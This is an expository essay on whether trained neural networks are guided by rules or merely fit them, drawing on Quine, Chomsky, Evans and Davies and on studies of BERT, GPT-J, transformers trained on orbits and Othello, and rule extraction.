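# Whether a trained neural network is guided by a rule or merely fits it

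## Quine's distinction and why it matters for trained networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets from examples. Nobody writes a rule for how the trained network should sort photographs or continue a sentence. An observer can still describe its behaviour with a rule, and often several different rules fit its outputs equally well. The question is whether one of these rules describes the network better than the others because something inside the network corresponds to it and produces the outputs. Philosophers and linguists argued over the same question about human speakers decades before today's networks existed, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the argument much of its vocabulary.

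In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that admit exactly the same infinite set of sentences. A grammar here is a finite set of rules that determines whether any given string of words is a proper English sentence. One grammar is old-fashioned and draws on the Latin grammarians, and the other is Otto Jespersen's streamlined system. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers, who learned from neither. According to Quine, neither grammar guides those speakers, apart from some remnants of schoolwork.

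For Quine, a rule fits behaviour whenever it truly describes the behaviour, whatever produces it. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it. Quine also requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it, which is a stronger condition than the word "cause" suggests. The law of falling bodies fits the motion of a dropped stone but does not guide it.

A rule can meet the causal requirement without meeting the stating requirement, and vice versa. A person may recite a rule of etiquette that has no influence on how he eats, while eating by another rule that he could not put into words. Here, "guides" therefore refers to the causal requirement alone. A rule guides a system, or is operative in it, when an internal state or process corresponding to the rule is among the causes of the system's behaviour. It guides the system in Quine's strict sense when the system also knows the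 rule and can state it.

Quine calls two rules, such as the two grammars, extensionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input. For example, "double the number and add two" and "add one to the number and double the result" give the same answer for any number, but someone who starts from 7 reaches 16 through 14 by the first rule and through 8 by the second. Two rules that agree on every case anyone has checked may still not be equivalent, because they may differ on a case nobody has tried. Quine admits that the real Jespersen and the real textbooks disagree at some points, but he stipulates that they are equivalent for the sake of the parable.

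### The middle position

Most people can state very few of the rules of their own language, so by the strict standard those rules do not guide them. Quine accepts this. He also thinks that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, rather than memorising them one at a time, because they can produce and understand endlessly many new ones. He regards this as too obvious to count as a claim. He doubts a further doctrine, which he attributes to the linguist Noam Chomsky and Chomsky's followers. According to this doctrine, one particular set of rules guides native speakers although they cannot state it, while a second, extensionally equivalent set does not. The first set would do more than merely fit speakers' behaviour, but would not guide it in the strict sense. Speakers would heed these rules, as Quine puts it, "inarticulately".

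Quine illustrates the difficulty with a schematic sentence of three parts, A, B and C. One grammar joins A to B first and then adds C. The other joins B to C first and then puts A in front. Both produce the string ABC, and they agree about every other sentence of the language too. If the doctrine is right, only one of these groupings is correct for the native speakers, but it is unclear how anyone could find out which.

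Judgements about whether a string is a proper sentence cannot decide between the two grammars, because the grammars agree on all of them. Simplicity does not settle the matter either. If every rival to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, a linguist could adopt the simplest one for convenience, and talk of hidden guidance would add nothing to the choice. The doctrine has content only where at least two manageable grammars compete. Quine objects that investigators who ask speakers whether "AB" is a real constituent of the sentence do not yet understand their own question. They are looking for a test of what counts as a real constituent, and a speaker's "yes" cannot supply one.

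Quine would accept evidence of further dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. Speakers might be willing to transform a sentence in some ways but not others, or they might accept some inferences and reject others. Linguists use tests of roughly this kind. For "Ann fed the dog", English has a stand-in for "fed the dog" ("Ben fed the dog, and Ann did so too") but no similar stand-in for "Ann fed", which suggests that the verb groups with "the dog". But speakers also accept "Ann fed, and Ben walked, the dog", where "Ann fed" behaves like a unit. Considering more dispositions adds evidence, but it also raises the question of which dispositions should count. Quine leaves open that an inquiry might convince him that speakers carry one grammar and not its equivalent, but he says this would depend partly on someone first making the criteria clearer.

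### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky denied that linguistics faces any special problem here. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), he argues that linguists are giving an ordinary explanation when they explain a speaker's behaviour by attributing to the speaker a mental structure that includes a certain rule. If the best available theory includes such a structure, we have as much reason to believe the structure exists as physicists have to believe in something posited by a comparably supported theory. Some other theory might also account for the data, but this is true in physics as well, and physicists do not conclude that there is no fact of the matter.

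Chomsky also questioned extensional equivalence itself. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist sympathetic to him, recounts the point in a conference talk (Pylyshyn 1988, in *Rules and Representations*). When people call two grammars equivalent, they mean only that the grammars coincide on some subset of the evidence, usually judgements about sentences, and there is no reason to stop at that subset. Chomsky's own example in the 1986 book is that facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English. If all children start with the same innate capacity for language, a theory of that capacity has to work for Japanese children too, and such a theory may leave room for only one of two supposedly equivalent English grammars.

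Opinion remains divided on whether this answers Quine. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, describes a general consensus that it does, but argues that the consensus is mistaken. King prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules that operate when a speaker processes them. A grammar might get the first kind right without describing the second. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, dismisses this approach. He argues that Quine, the philosophers Stephen Stich and John Searle, and now Devitt have all pressed the same objection, and that Chomsky's side has answered it repeatedly.

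Chomsky seems to be right about the evidence, and Quine had half granted this when he mentioned transformations and inferences. Two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences may still predict different slips of the tongue or different delays in understanding. Chomsky's reply does less to meet Quine's other request. Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two differ in content, and "this rule is in the speaker's mind and that one is not" leaves it unclear what would have to be going on in the speaker's head. Pylyshyn defends Chomsky by separating what a claim is from how anyone might test it. He argues that a claim with definite truth conditions is legitimate even if nobody can yet think of an experiment to test it. That is fair, but truth conditions are a large part of what Quine was asking for.

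Pylyshyn observes that a theory that "involves rules" may imply more or less about the system it describes.

- In the weakest case only the extension matters, and the rules as a group account for the behaviour.
- A theory may also hold that the rules fall into groups with real relations between them. The rules for forming words, for instance, supply the material on which the rules of pronunciation work.
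- A more committed theory takes each rule to correspond to its own internal object or property. Replacing forty rules by an equivalent thirty would then describe a different physical system, and one kind of evidence for such a theory is that single rules can come and go while the others stay.
- The most committed theory extends this to the symbols inside each rule and the way they are put together. Only here does Pylyshyn speak of explicit representation.

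Planets fit the laws of motion, but nobody thinks a planet has one internal part for each law, let alone that it reads the laws from a stored text. Human vision is less clear-cut. The visual system behaves as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, but Pylyshyn notes that nobody believes it represents that assumption explicitly; the constraint is implicit in how the system is built.

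He also gives an example of evidence that can distinguish theories when input and output can't. Suppose two theories predict people's response times equally well. One calculates the time from an equation, while in the other the time corresponds to the number of operations the person's mind performs. He says psychologists would prefer the second, and would be right to, because it ties the measurement to the process that produces the behaviour. This kind of evidence is hard to get for most neural networks, since a standard network performs the same number of operations on an easy input as on a hard input of the same size. Other kinds of evidence about networks make up for this.

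### Inside a trained network

A network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A photograph enters as the brightness of its pixels, and a text as a series of numerical codes for words or pieces of words. Between input and output are layers of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and one further fixed number, and applies a simple operation to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which passes to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations vary with the network's input. Modern language models have a more elaborate layout, chiefly so that the processing of one word can draw on the words before it, but they too consist of layers with weights and activations.

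Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this, often millions of times. Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the layers, but the training procedure sets the final weights, and the engineers may not know what rule, if any, those weights carry out.

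Engineers usually hold back some examples from training and test the network on them. A look-up table, which stores a separate answer for each input, would have no answer for an input missing from it. Success on held-out data is thus evidence that the network has not learned each case separately, which Quine took for granted about speakers. It does not settle which rule the network has picked up instead.

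A classifier outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "neither". A language model takes text and outputs a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers first train a language model to predict very large amounts of existing text, then usually train it further to give useful answers.

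In 1968 Chomsky called the probability of a sentence a useless notion, because the chance that he would utter any given English sentence was indistinguishable from the chance that he would utter a given Japanese one. Quine replied that dispositions are always relative to circumstances, and that solubility would be an idle notion if it meant the probability of dissolving whether or not there was any water. The probabilities in a language model are of the kind Quine defended, since each is conditional on the preceding text.

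Two small networks can reproduce the case of the Danish schoolboys. Each takes two inputs, which are either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each has two hidden units, which replace negative totals with zero. In the counting network, the first unit adds the inputs, and the second adds them and subtracts one. The output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's. In the comparing network, the first unit subtracts the second input from the first, and the second unit does the reverse. The output is the sum of the two activations.

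| Inputs | Counting network: activations | Output | Comparing network: activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks fit the rule "add the inputs, and take away two if both are on" and the rule "output 1 if the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". The rules are extensionally equivalent because they give the same output on all four possible inputs. The training error doesn't distinguish the networks either, since it is zero for both. But the first rule matches what happens inside the counting network, and the second matches what happens inside the comparing network.

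An experimenter can confirm this by forcing the second unit to zero in each network. The counting network still adds but loses the correction, so it outputs 2 when both inputs are on and is otherwise unaffected. The comparing network fails when only the second input is on and remains right in the other three cases. Each network loses one part of a rule and keeps the rest, which is the sort of evidence Pylyshyn had in mind for treating the parts of a rule as real. The equivalence also depends on which inputs are considered. When both inputs are one half, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0, so Chomsky's remark about subsets of the evidence applies even to networks this small.

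The units in these two networks have obvious functions because the weights are simple enough to choose by hand, whereas a large language model has billions of weights or more, and a single activation in it may respond to many unrelated things. Quine's distinction still applies to both kinds of network in the same way. A Danish schoolboy has a textbook, and an ordinary computer program has source code in which a programmer wrote the rule. A trained network has no such written version of the rule it has learned, so it belongs with the native speaker, in the middle position that Quine found hard to make sense of.

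Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input to compare the results, as often as they like. No experimenter can do anything close to this with a native speaker's living brain. People who use a commercial model through a website can't do it either, because they see only the model's outputs. Quine wanted talk of implicit guidance to connect with observable behaviour in observable circumstances, and for a network those circumstances can include changes made inside it.

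We have plenty of evidence about what happens inside a trained network, but we lack criteria for deciding whether it shows that a rule guides the network. A complete record of a network's activations is a long list of numbers that doesn't show which of them, if any, correspond to which part of a rule, so someone has to decide what would count as a correspondence. For human speakers, the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed looking for a single internal cause behind all the outputs that one part of a rule covers. Quine's own test was whether whoever follows the rule can state it. An image classifier automatically fails this test because it can output only scores for labels, while a language model can at least produce the words.

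## What a network's outputs can and cannot show

To decide between rules that might be producing a network's behaviour, a tester can find an input on which the rules give different outputs and run the network on it. If the network's output differs from a rule's, that rule does not fit and so cannot be all that guides the network.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs correctly. The network fits the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog", but it may fit "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" just as well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the training set contains 500 cats, all with pointy ears and slitted pupils, and 500 dogs, all with floppy ears and round pupils. Both rules label all 1,000 photographs correctly. They also correctly label 200 held-out photographs from the same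 source, because each ear shape occurs with the same pupil shape there too.

The tester then edits some photographs so that the two features conflict. A hundred animals get pointy ears and round pupils, and another hundred get floppy ears and slitted pupils. The animals' actual species doesn't matter, since the test is about the network. Suppose the network labels the first hundred "cat" and the second hundred "dog". The ear rule gives the same label as the network in all 200 cases, and the pupil rule gives the opposite label each time, which rules it out.

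That does not yet establish the ear rule. A third possible rule scores the ears from −1 (floppy) to 1 (pointy) and the pupils from −1 (round) to 1 (slitted). It multiplies the ear score by 0.7 and the pupil score by 0.3, and outputs "cat" if the sum is above zero.

| Ears | Pupils | Ear rule | Pupil rule | Weighted rule (total) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointy | slitted | cat | cat | cat (1.0) | cat |
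| pointy | round | cat | dog | cat (0.4) | cat |
| floppy | slitted | dog | cat | dog (−0.4) | dog |
| floppy | round | dog | dog | dog (−1.0) | dog |

The ears outweigh the pupils in every row, so the weighted rule and the ear rule always agree here. They can give different labels when the ears are half-raised. With an ear score of 0.2 and round pupils, the total is 0.14 − 0.3 = −0.16, so the weighted rule outputs "dog", while the ear rule outputs "cat" for any ear score above zero. The tester could raise the ears little by little and note where the label changes. With round pupils, it changes at an ear score of about 0.43 if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and at about 0.67 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. The tester could also check the classifier's "cat" score, which under a pure ear rule should stay the same when only the pupils change.

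Each of these tests can distinguish only between rules that somebody has thought of. If the editing software lengthens the whiskers whenever it sharpens the ears, a rule about whiskers might also fit all the outputs so far. Budding describes a real case of this kind, which Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. An image classifier labelled horses correctly by relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

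Some researchers deliberately choose inputs to provoke mistakes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this with sequences of moves, for networks trained on a board game. It counts a move as accepted if the network gives it at least a certain probability, and then measures how far the accepted moves overlap with the legal ones.

Budding points out that even after a test on conflicting images, the remaining rule only describes the network's behaviour, without identifying anything inside the network that would explain why the description is right. The test is therefore much better at ruling out a rule than at establishing that the network is guided by one. If a network ignores pupils, the test shows that it is not guided by the pupil rule, without anyone having to look inside it, but if a network behaves as the ear rule requires, the test does not show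 whether that rule guides it.

### A hundred networks with the same test score

The problem also arises with real networks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards, and fine-tuned it 100 separate times, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower task. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

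The task was to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A network can do quite well without using sentence structure. One shortcut, the lexical overlap rule, is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This gives the right answer for "The doctor and the lawyer danced" and "The doctor danced", but the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

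McCoy and colleagues tested the networks on ordinary held-out examples and then on HANS, a separate collection with many sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three rows contain only pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Worst network | Best network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out examples | 83.6 | 84.8 | about 84 |
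| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 |

On the ordinary examples, pairs of networks agreed on the label 93.1% of the time on average. Nobody could have told from those results that some networks would fail every subject-object swap while others would get most of them right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights achieve about the same training error, and that the random starting weights and the order of the training examples determine which one a run reaches.

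The worst networks fit the overlap rule on swaps, but even the best ones don't fit grammar, since a network that handled subjects and objects properly would score close to 100%, and guessing would give 50%. All 100 networks also failed almost completely on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", from which they concluded that the senators helped the managers. When the conclusion did follow from a passive sentence, they were right at least 99% of the time, so they were accepting nearly every conclusion drawn from a passive. Neither rule describes a network that scores 66% on swaps and 4% or less on passives.

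Juneja and colleagues later found that the behavioural difference goes along with a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that when they divided the 100 networks by their scores on the overlap examples, the two groups occupied separate basins, which are regions of possible weight settings where the error stays low, with higher error between them. The paper describes one group as using syntactic features and the other as using something like a bag of words, a method that ignores word order. The separate basins show that the groups differ internally, but not that these descriptions are accurate.

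### Rules against analogies

McCoy and colleagues compared a shortcut with the correct answer. Two theories are harder to compare when both predict correct answers. Researchers had often taken a language model's success with regular grammar, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, as evidence that it had inferred rules. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues object in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025) that a system could do equally well by comparing each new case with remembered examples. Where a pattern has hardly any exceptions, the two methods give the same results.

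Hofmann and colleagues therefore chose a less regular pattern, the English noun endings "-ity" and "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" (availability), and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 50 words with each of these four adjective endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none of them occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. They then used 12 prompts to test which of the two possible nouns GPT-J gave a higher probability.

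For comparison, they trained two much simpler programs on the relevant word pairs from GPT-J's training text. The Minimal Generalization Learner forms rules by merging individual pairs into broader patterns, then applies whichever matching pattern has been most reliable. The Generalized Context Model stores all the pairs and picks the ending whose stored examples are collectively most similar to the new adjective. Each program had one version that counted every word once and another that counted every occurrence, giving common words more weight. The table shows how often each program's choice matched GPT-J's.

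| Adjective ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the theories. In the last two, the analogy program that counts occurrences fits GPT-J best. The invented word "pepulative" shows why it can differ from the others. The rule program adds "-ity" because the word ends in "-tive". But "manipulative" is one of the closest real words, and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The analogy program that counts occurrences picks "-ness", as does GPT-J.

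The margins are small, however. For "-ive" words, the lead over the rule program that counts occurrences is not statistically significant. Even the best of the four programs is a fairly poor description of GPT-J, since it disagrees with GPT-J about three times in ten, and a coin toss would disagree about five times in ten.

In the preprint of the study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) describe a second test, which uses real words. According to the rule theories they consider, a speaker who has a rule for forming "selfishness" does not need to store the word, so the word's frequency should make no difference. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of the noun that occurs in its training text and the alternative that does not. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times than about nouns that occurred at most ten times.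 This held for all ten adjective endings they examined, including the most regular ones, and for every prompt.

This is good evidence against a mechanism that uses only a rule. It is weaker evidence against rules as such, because a network might apply a rule and also remember common words, with both affecting the probability. *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, the University of Oxford's press summary of the study, describes GPT-J as behaving "as if" it had kept a trace of every example. The qualification matters because all of this evidence comes from outputs. "Choose the ending with the most similar stored examples" is also a procedure that a network could carry out or merely imitate. Hofmann and colleagues reserve the word "rule" for patterns that depend only on a symbolic description of the input, but the question of whether GPT-J uses a procedure or merely fits it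 applies to analogy too.

The preprint also compares the models with 22 native speakers. The analogy program that counts each word once came closest to the speakers, matching their choices on 76% of the "-ive" words. GPT-J matched them on 63% and the larger GPT-4 on only 44%. Two other studies also find differences between people and networks on new words. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) uses invented Spanish verbs that an earlier experiment had given to 107 native speakers. The task is to produce a third form of a verb from two others. The networks learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as the speakers did. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people readily generalised a new word from its grammatical form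 alone, using the relation between active and passive sentences, but the language models behaved quite differently. In both studies, a network's success on familiar words did not show how it would treat new ones.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the same orbits from a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next, so good predictions alone can't show which one a network uses, if either.

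Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the network predicted the rest badly.

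Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. In Newton's formula, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance. As a check, they ran the same search on a simple predictor that was given the true masses and positions, and it recovered Newton's law all five times. The search method therefore works, although this predictor's task was easier because it didn't have to work out the masses from a series of positions.

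The experiment is one case of a more general test. Vafa and colleagues choose a candidate description of the underlying state, such as the arrangement of pieces on a game board. They fine-tune the network on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on that state, and look at how it extends each task to new inputs. If the network uses the state, it should give the same answer on each task to inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers to inputs that lead to different states.

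They applied this to networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but in the new tasks it often failed to tell different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. It may therefore track just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal. Some of their other results suggest otherwise. When they fine-tuned the transformer to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without the earlier training. The earlier training had evidently given it a good deal of usable information about the board.

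How a network learns a related task is one of the further dispositions that Quine was willing to count as evidence. Anyone can observe it, and it can distinguish two networks that predict the same orbits. But it also raises Quine's difficulty again about which dispositions should count. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking the network that gives the wrong forces is no longer the one that predicted the orbits. Even if the failure shows that the original network had not learned Newton's law as a general rule, it could still have been guided by another rule for orbits, such as Kepler's ellipses, that doesn't give the forces.

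Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network each interval as a separate symbol, so it had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then tried to recover physical quantities from its activations. With 100 past positions, they recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

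The second result makes sense mathematically. For short time steps, the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to supply something equivalent to that last term, and the acceleration gives the force. A network that sees a long series of positions can fit the curve and continue it, and in these experiments it predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues call the two kinds of network Newtonian and Keplerian. They based these labels on what they could find in the activations, although finding a quantity there does not show that the network uses it. They had to look inside the networks to tell the two kinds apart, because both are trained to match the true orbits.

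### Readable rules that imitate a network

The rival rules so far have come from people, but rule extraction produces them automatically by training a simple, readable model to imitate a network. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described an influential method called TREPAN. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. A question might be whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms.

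TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples and records the network's labels, whether or not they are correct. It then splits the examples by the question that best separates these labels, and repeats this within each branch. Because there is no limit on querying the network, TREPAN also makes up new examples that belong in a given branch and has the network label them. It always extends the branch with the most to gain, calculated as the share of examples that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those that the tree still labels differently from the network. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 questions in their experiments to keep the trees readable.

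They judged each tree partly by its fidelity, the percentage of test examples to which it gave the same label as the network. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a task about DNA to 95.9% on one about voting records in the US Congress. The tree for heart disease had about 12 questions and agreed with its network on 94.1% of test examples.

Fidelity measures only fit, because it is calculated from just the tree's labels and the network's labels. Craven and Shavlik count it as an advantage that TREPAN treats the network as a black box and could equally be used on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by comparing it with stored ones. A tree could imitate such a classifier very well even though the classifier contains no series of questions. Similarly, in an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tree only three questions deep agrees 92.1% of the time with a model that combines the results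 of many trees. A deeper tree would agree more often but be harder to read. The extracted rule therefore depends partly on how much complexity the reader will accept, and not only on the model.

Fidelity also depends on the test examples. Suppose the cat-and-dog network classifies photographs only by the ears, and 50 out of 1,000 test photographs have conflicting features. A tree that uses only the pupils then has a fidelity of 95%, but it would have 100% if none of the photographs had conflicting features.

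High accuracy also inflates fidelity, the rate at which a rule and a network agree. If a network and an unrelated rule each give the correct label 95% of the time, they must agree at least 90% of the time because both are usually right. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore also measures fidelity on the examples that the network gets wrong. Agreement on those examples is more informative because it cannot come from both being right.

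A simple formula can closely match a network's outputs and still miss what makes the network good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, to the network's predictions. The formula matched the predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the formula's was 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. The part of the network's predictions that the formula missed therefore included whatever made the network more accurate than a linear formula.

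Extracted rules can still be good summaries and suggest hypotheses to test. But even if a rule matched the network on every test example, it might not correspond to anything inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules behind networks that make predictions from tables of data. In addition to using three measures of agreement, it therefore requires that the rule still match the network after an experimenter disables internal components that the rule doesn't mention.

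### Rules that agree on every input

Testing can distinguish two rules only if they disagree on some input, and extensionally equivalent rules never do. For example, the weighted rule for cats and dogs, which adds up a score, is equivalent to a rule that first uses the pupils to set a threshold for the ears. If the pupils are round, the ear score must exceed 0.43 for "cat". If they are slitted, it need only exceed −0.43, and in between the threshold shifts in proportion. This is the same inequality with its terms rearranged, so the two rules give the same label for every possible photograph. The first rule combines two pieces of evidence, while the second uses one feature to determine how to treat the other. A network could be built either way, and its labels would not show which.

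In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that a machine is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything a person might type to it. He imagines that programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly to whatever the other types. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the way the current one has gone, then types the next reply. It would respond as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all, because it only looks up its replies. If he is right, whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

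Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects specifically to the look-up machine. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that Block's argument is unsound, and that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Their dispute is about what intelligence is. Whichever of them is right, looking up an answer is a different process from working it out, and only a system that works out the answer is guided by the rule for doing so.

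Suppose two programs give the day of the week for any date from 2000 to 2099. One counts the days since the start of 2000 and takes the remainder after dividing by seven. The other looks up the date in a table of all 36,525 dates and their days. Their outputs match for every date in that range. A date in 2100 might distinguish them, because the table has no entry for it. But if the programs can only receive dates from those hundred years, the table covers every possible input, and no held-out date can show which program uses it.

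A real language model is too small to be a complete table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, there are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible texts of 1,000 items, far more than any computer could store separately. This argument relies on the network's size as well as its outputs, and it rules out only a complete table. A network might still store many examples and fill in the gaps by similarity, as Hofmann and colleagues suspect GPT-J does, or it might use one of several general procedures that give the same results.

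Block's account of dispositions explains why collecting more of a network's dispositions will not show whether it is guided by a rule. Block describes a disposition, roughly, as a possibly infinite list of statements such as "if this input occurs, the system gives that output". A complete list of a network's dispositions to respond to inputs would therefore contain the same information as a complete look-up table. The two calendar programs have the same list, but changing one entry in the table would affect a single date, while replacing the seven in the other program would affect almost all dates.

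## One internal cause behind many outputs

The British philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine with a distinction like the one between the two calendar programs. Two theories can have the same results even though one derives many results from each axiom, or basic statement, and the other has a separate axiom for each result. Evans proposed looking for the same pattern among the causes of a speaker's behaviour. Martin Davies refined the proposal in papers from 1987 and 1989.

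In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates. A predicate is an expression, such as "is bald", that describes whoever the name refers to. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. A theory of meaning for the language has to give the meaning of each one.

One such theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence, such as "John is bald" or "John is happy". A rival theory has 20. Ten specify who each name refers to, and ten specify what each predicate contributes to a sentence. The axiom for "is bald" is that a sentence joining a name to "is bald" is true if and only if the person named is bald. The meaning of "John is bald" then follows from the axioms for "John" and "is bald". The two theories are extensionally equivalent, and both fit anyone who understands the language.

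Few speakers could state either theory, so the question is which, if either, they know tacitly. If tacitly knowing a theory just meant tending to judge the meanings of sentences as the theory requires, everyone who tacitly knew the 20-axiom theory would also tacitly know the 100-axiom theory, as *Interpreting Images* points out in applying Evans's example to the understanding of pictures. That is hard to accept, because only the shorter theory could explain how a speaker understands a sentence she has never heard.

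### A shared state for each word

Evans proposed that a speaker who tacitly knows a theory has a separate disposition for each of its axioms. The disposition for "John" is, roughly, to judge, whenever she hears "John" joined to a predicate she understands, that the sentence is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes.

Someone who has memorised all 100 sentences also makes the right judgement whenever she hears "John", so Evans requires "full-blooded" dispositions. A single state inside the speaker must be among the causes of all ten judgements about sentences containing "John". Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, quotes the resulting count of 20 such states. Each sentence involves two of them, and each state helps to explain the speaker's response to ten sentences.

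Wright objects that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans explains the disposition for a name by assuming that the speaker understands predicates, and the disposition for a predicate by assuming that she understands names. Davies's version avoids this by comparing whole derivations with whole causal explanations. If the axioms that a theory uses to derive the meanings of some sentences are enough to derive the meaning of a further sentence, then the states that explain the speaker's judgements about the original sentences must also be enough to explain her judgement about the further one.

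For example, in the 20-axiom theory, the meaning of "Harry is sad" follows from the axioms for "Harry" and "is sad", and the meaning of "John is happy" follows from the axioms for "John" and "is happy". Those four axioms also give the meaning of "Harry is happy". If a speaker tacitly knows this theory, the states behind her judgements about the first two sentences are enough for her to understand "Harry is happy", even if she has never heard it. If she tacitly knows only the 100-axiom theory, the states behind those two judgements don't help her understand a third sentence.

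Ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate together use all 20 axioms. If a speaker already understands each word separately, the states behind their understanding of those ten sentences must therefore be enough for the other 90. But a learner who had heard only those ten might not know what each word contributed, because no word would have occurred twice.

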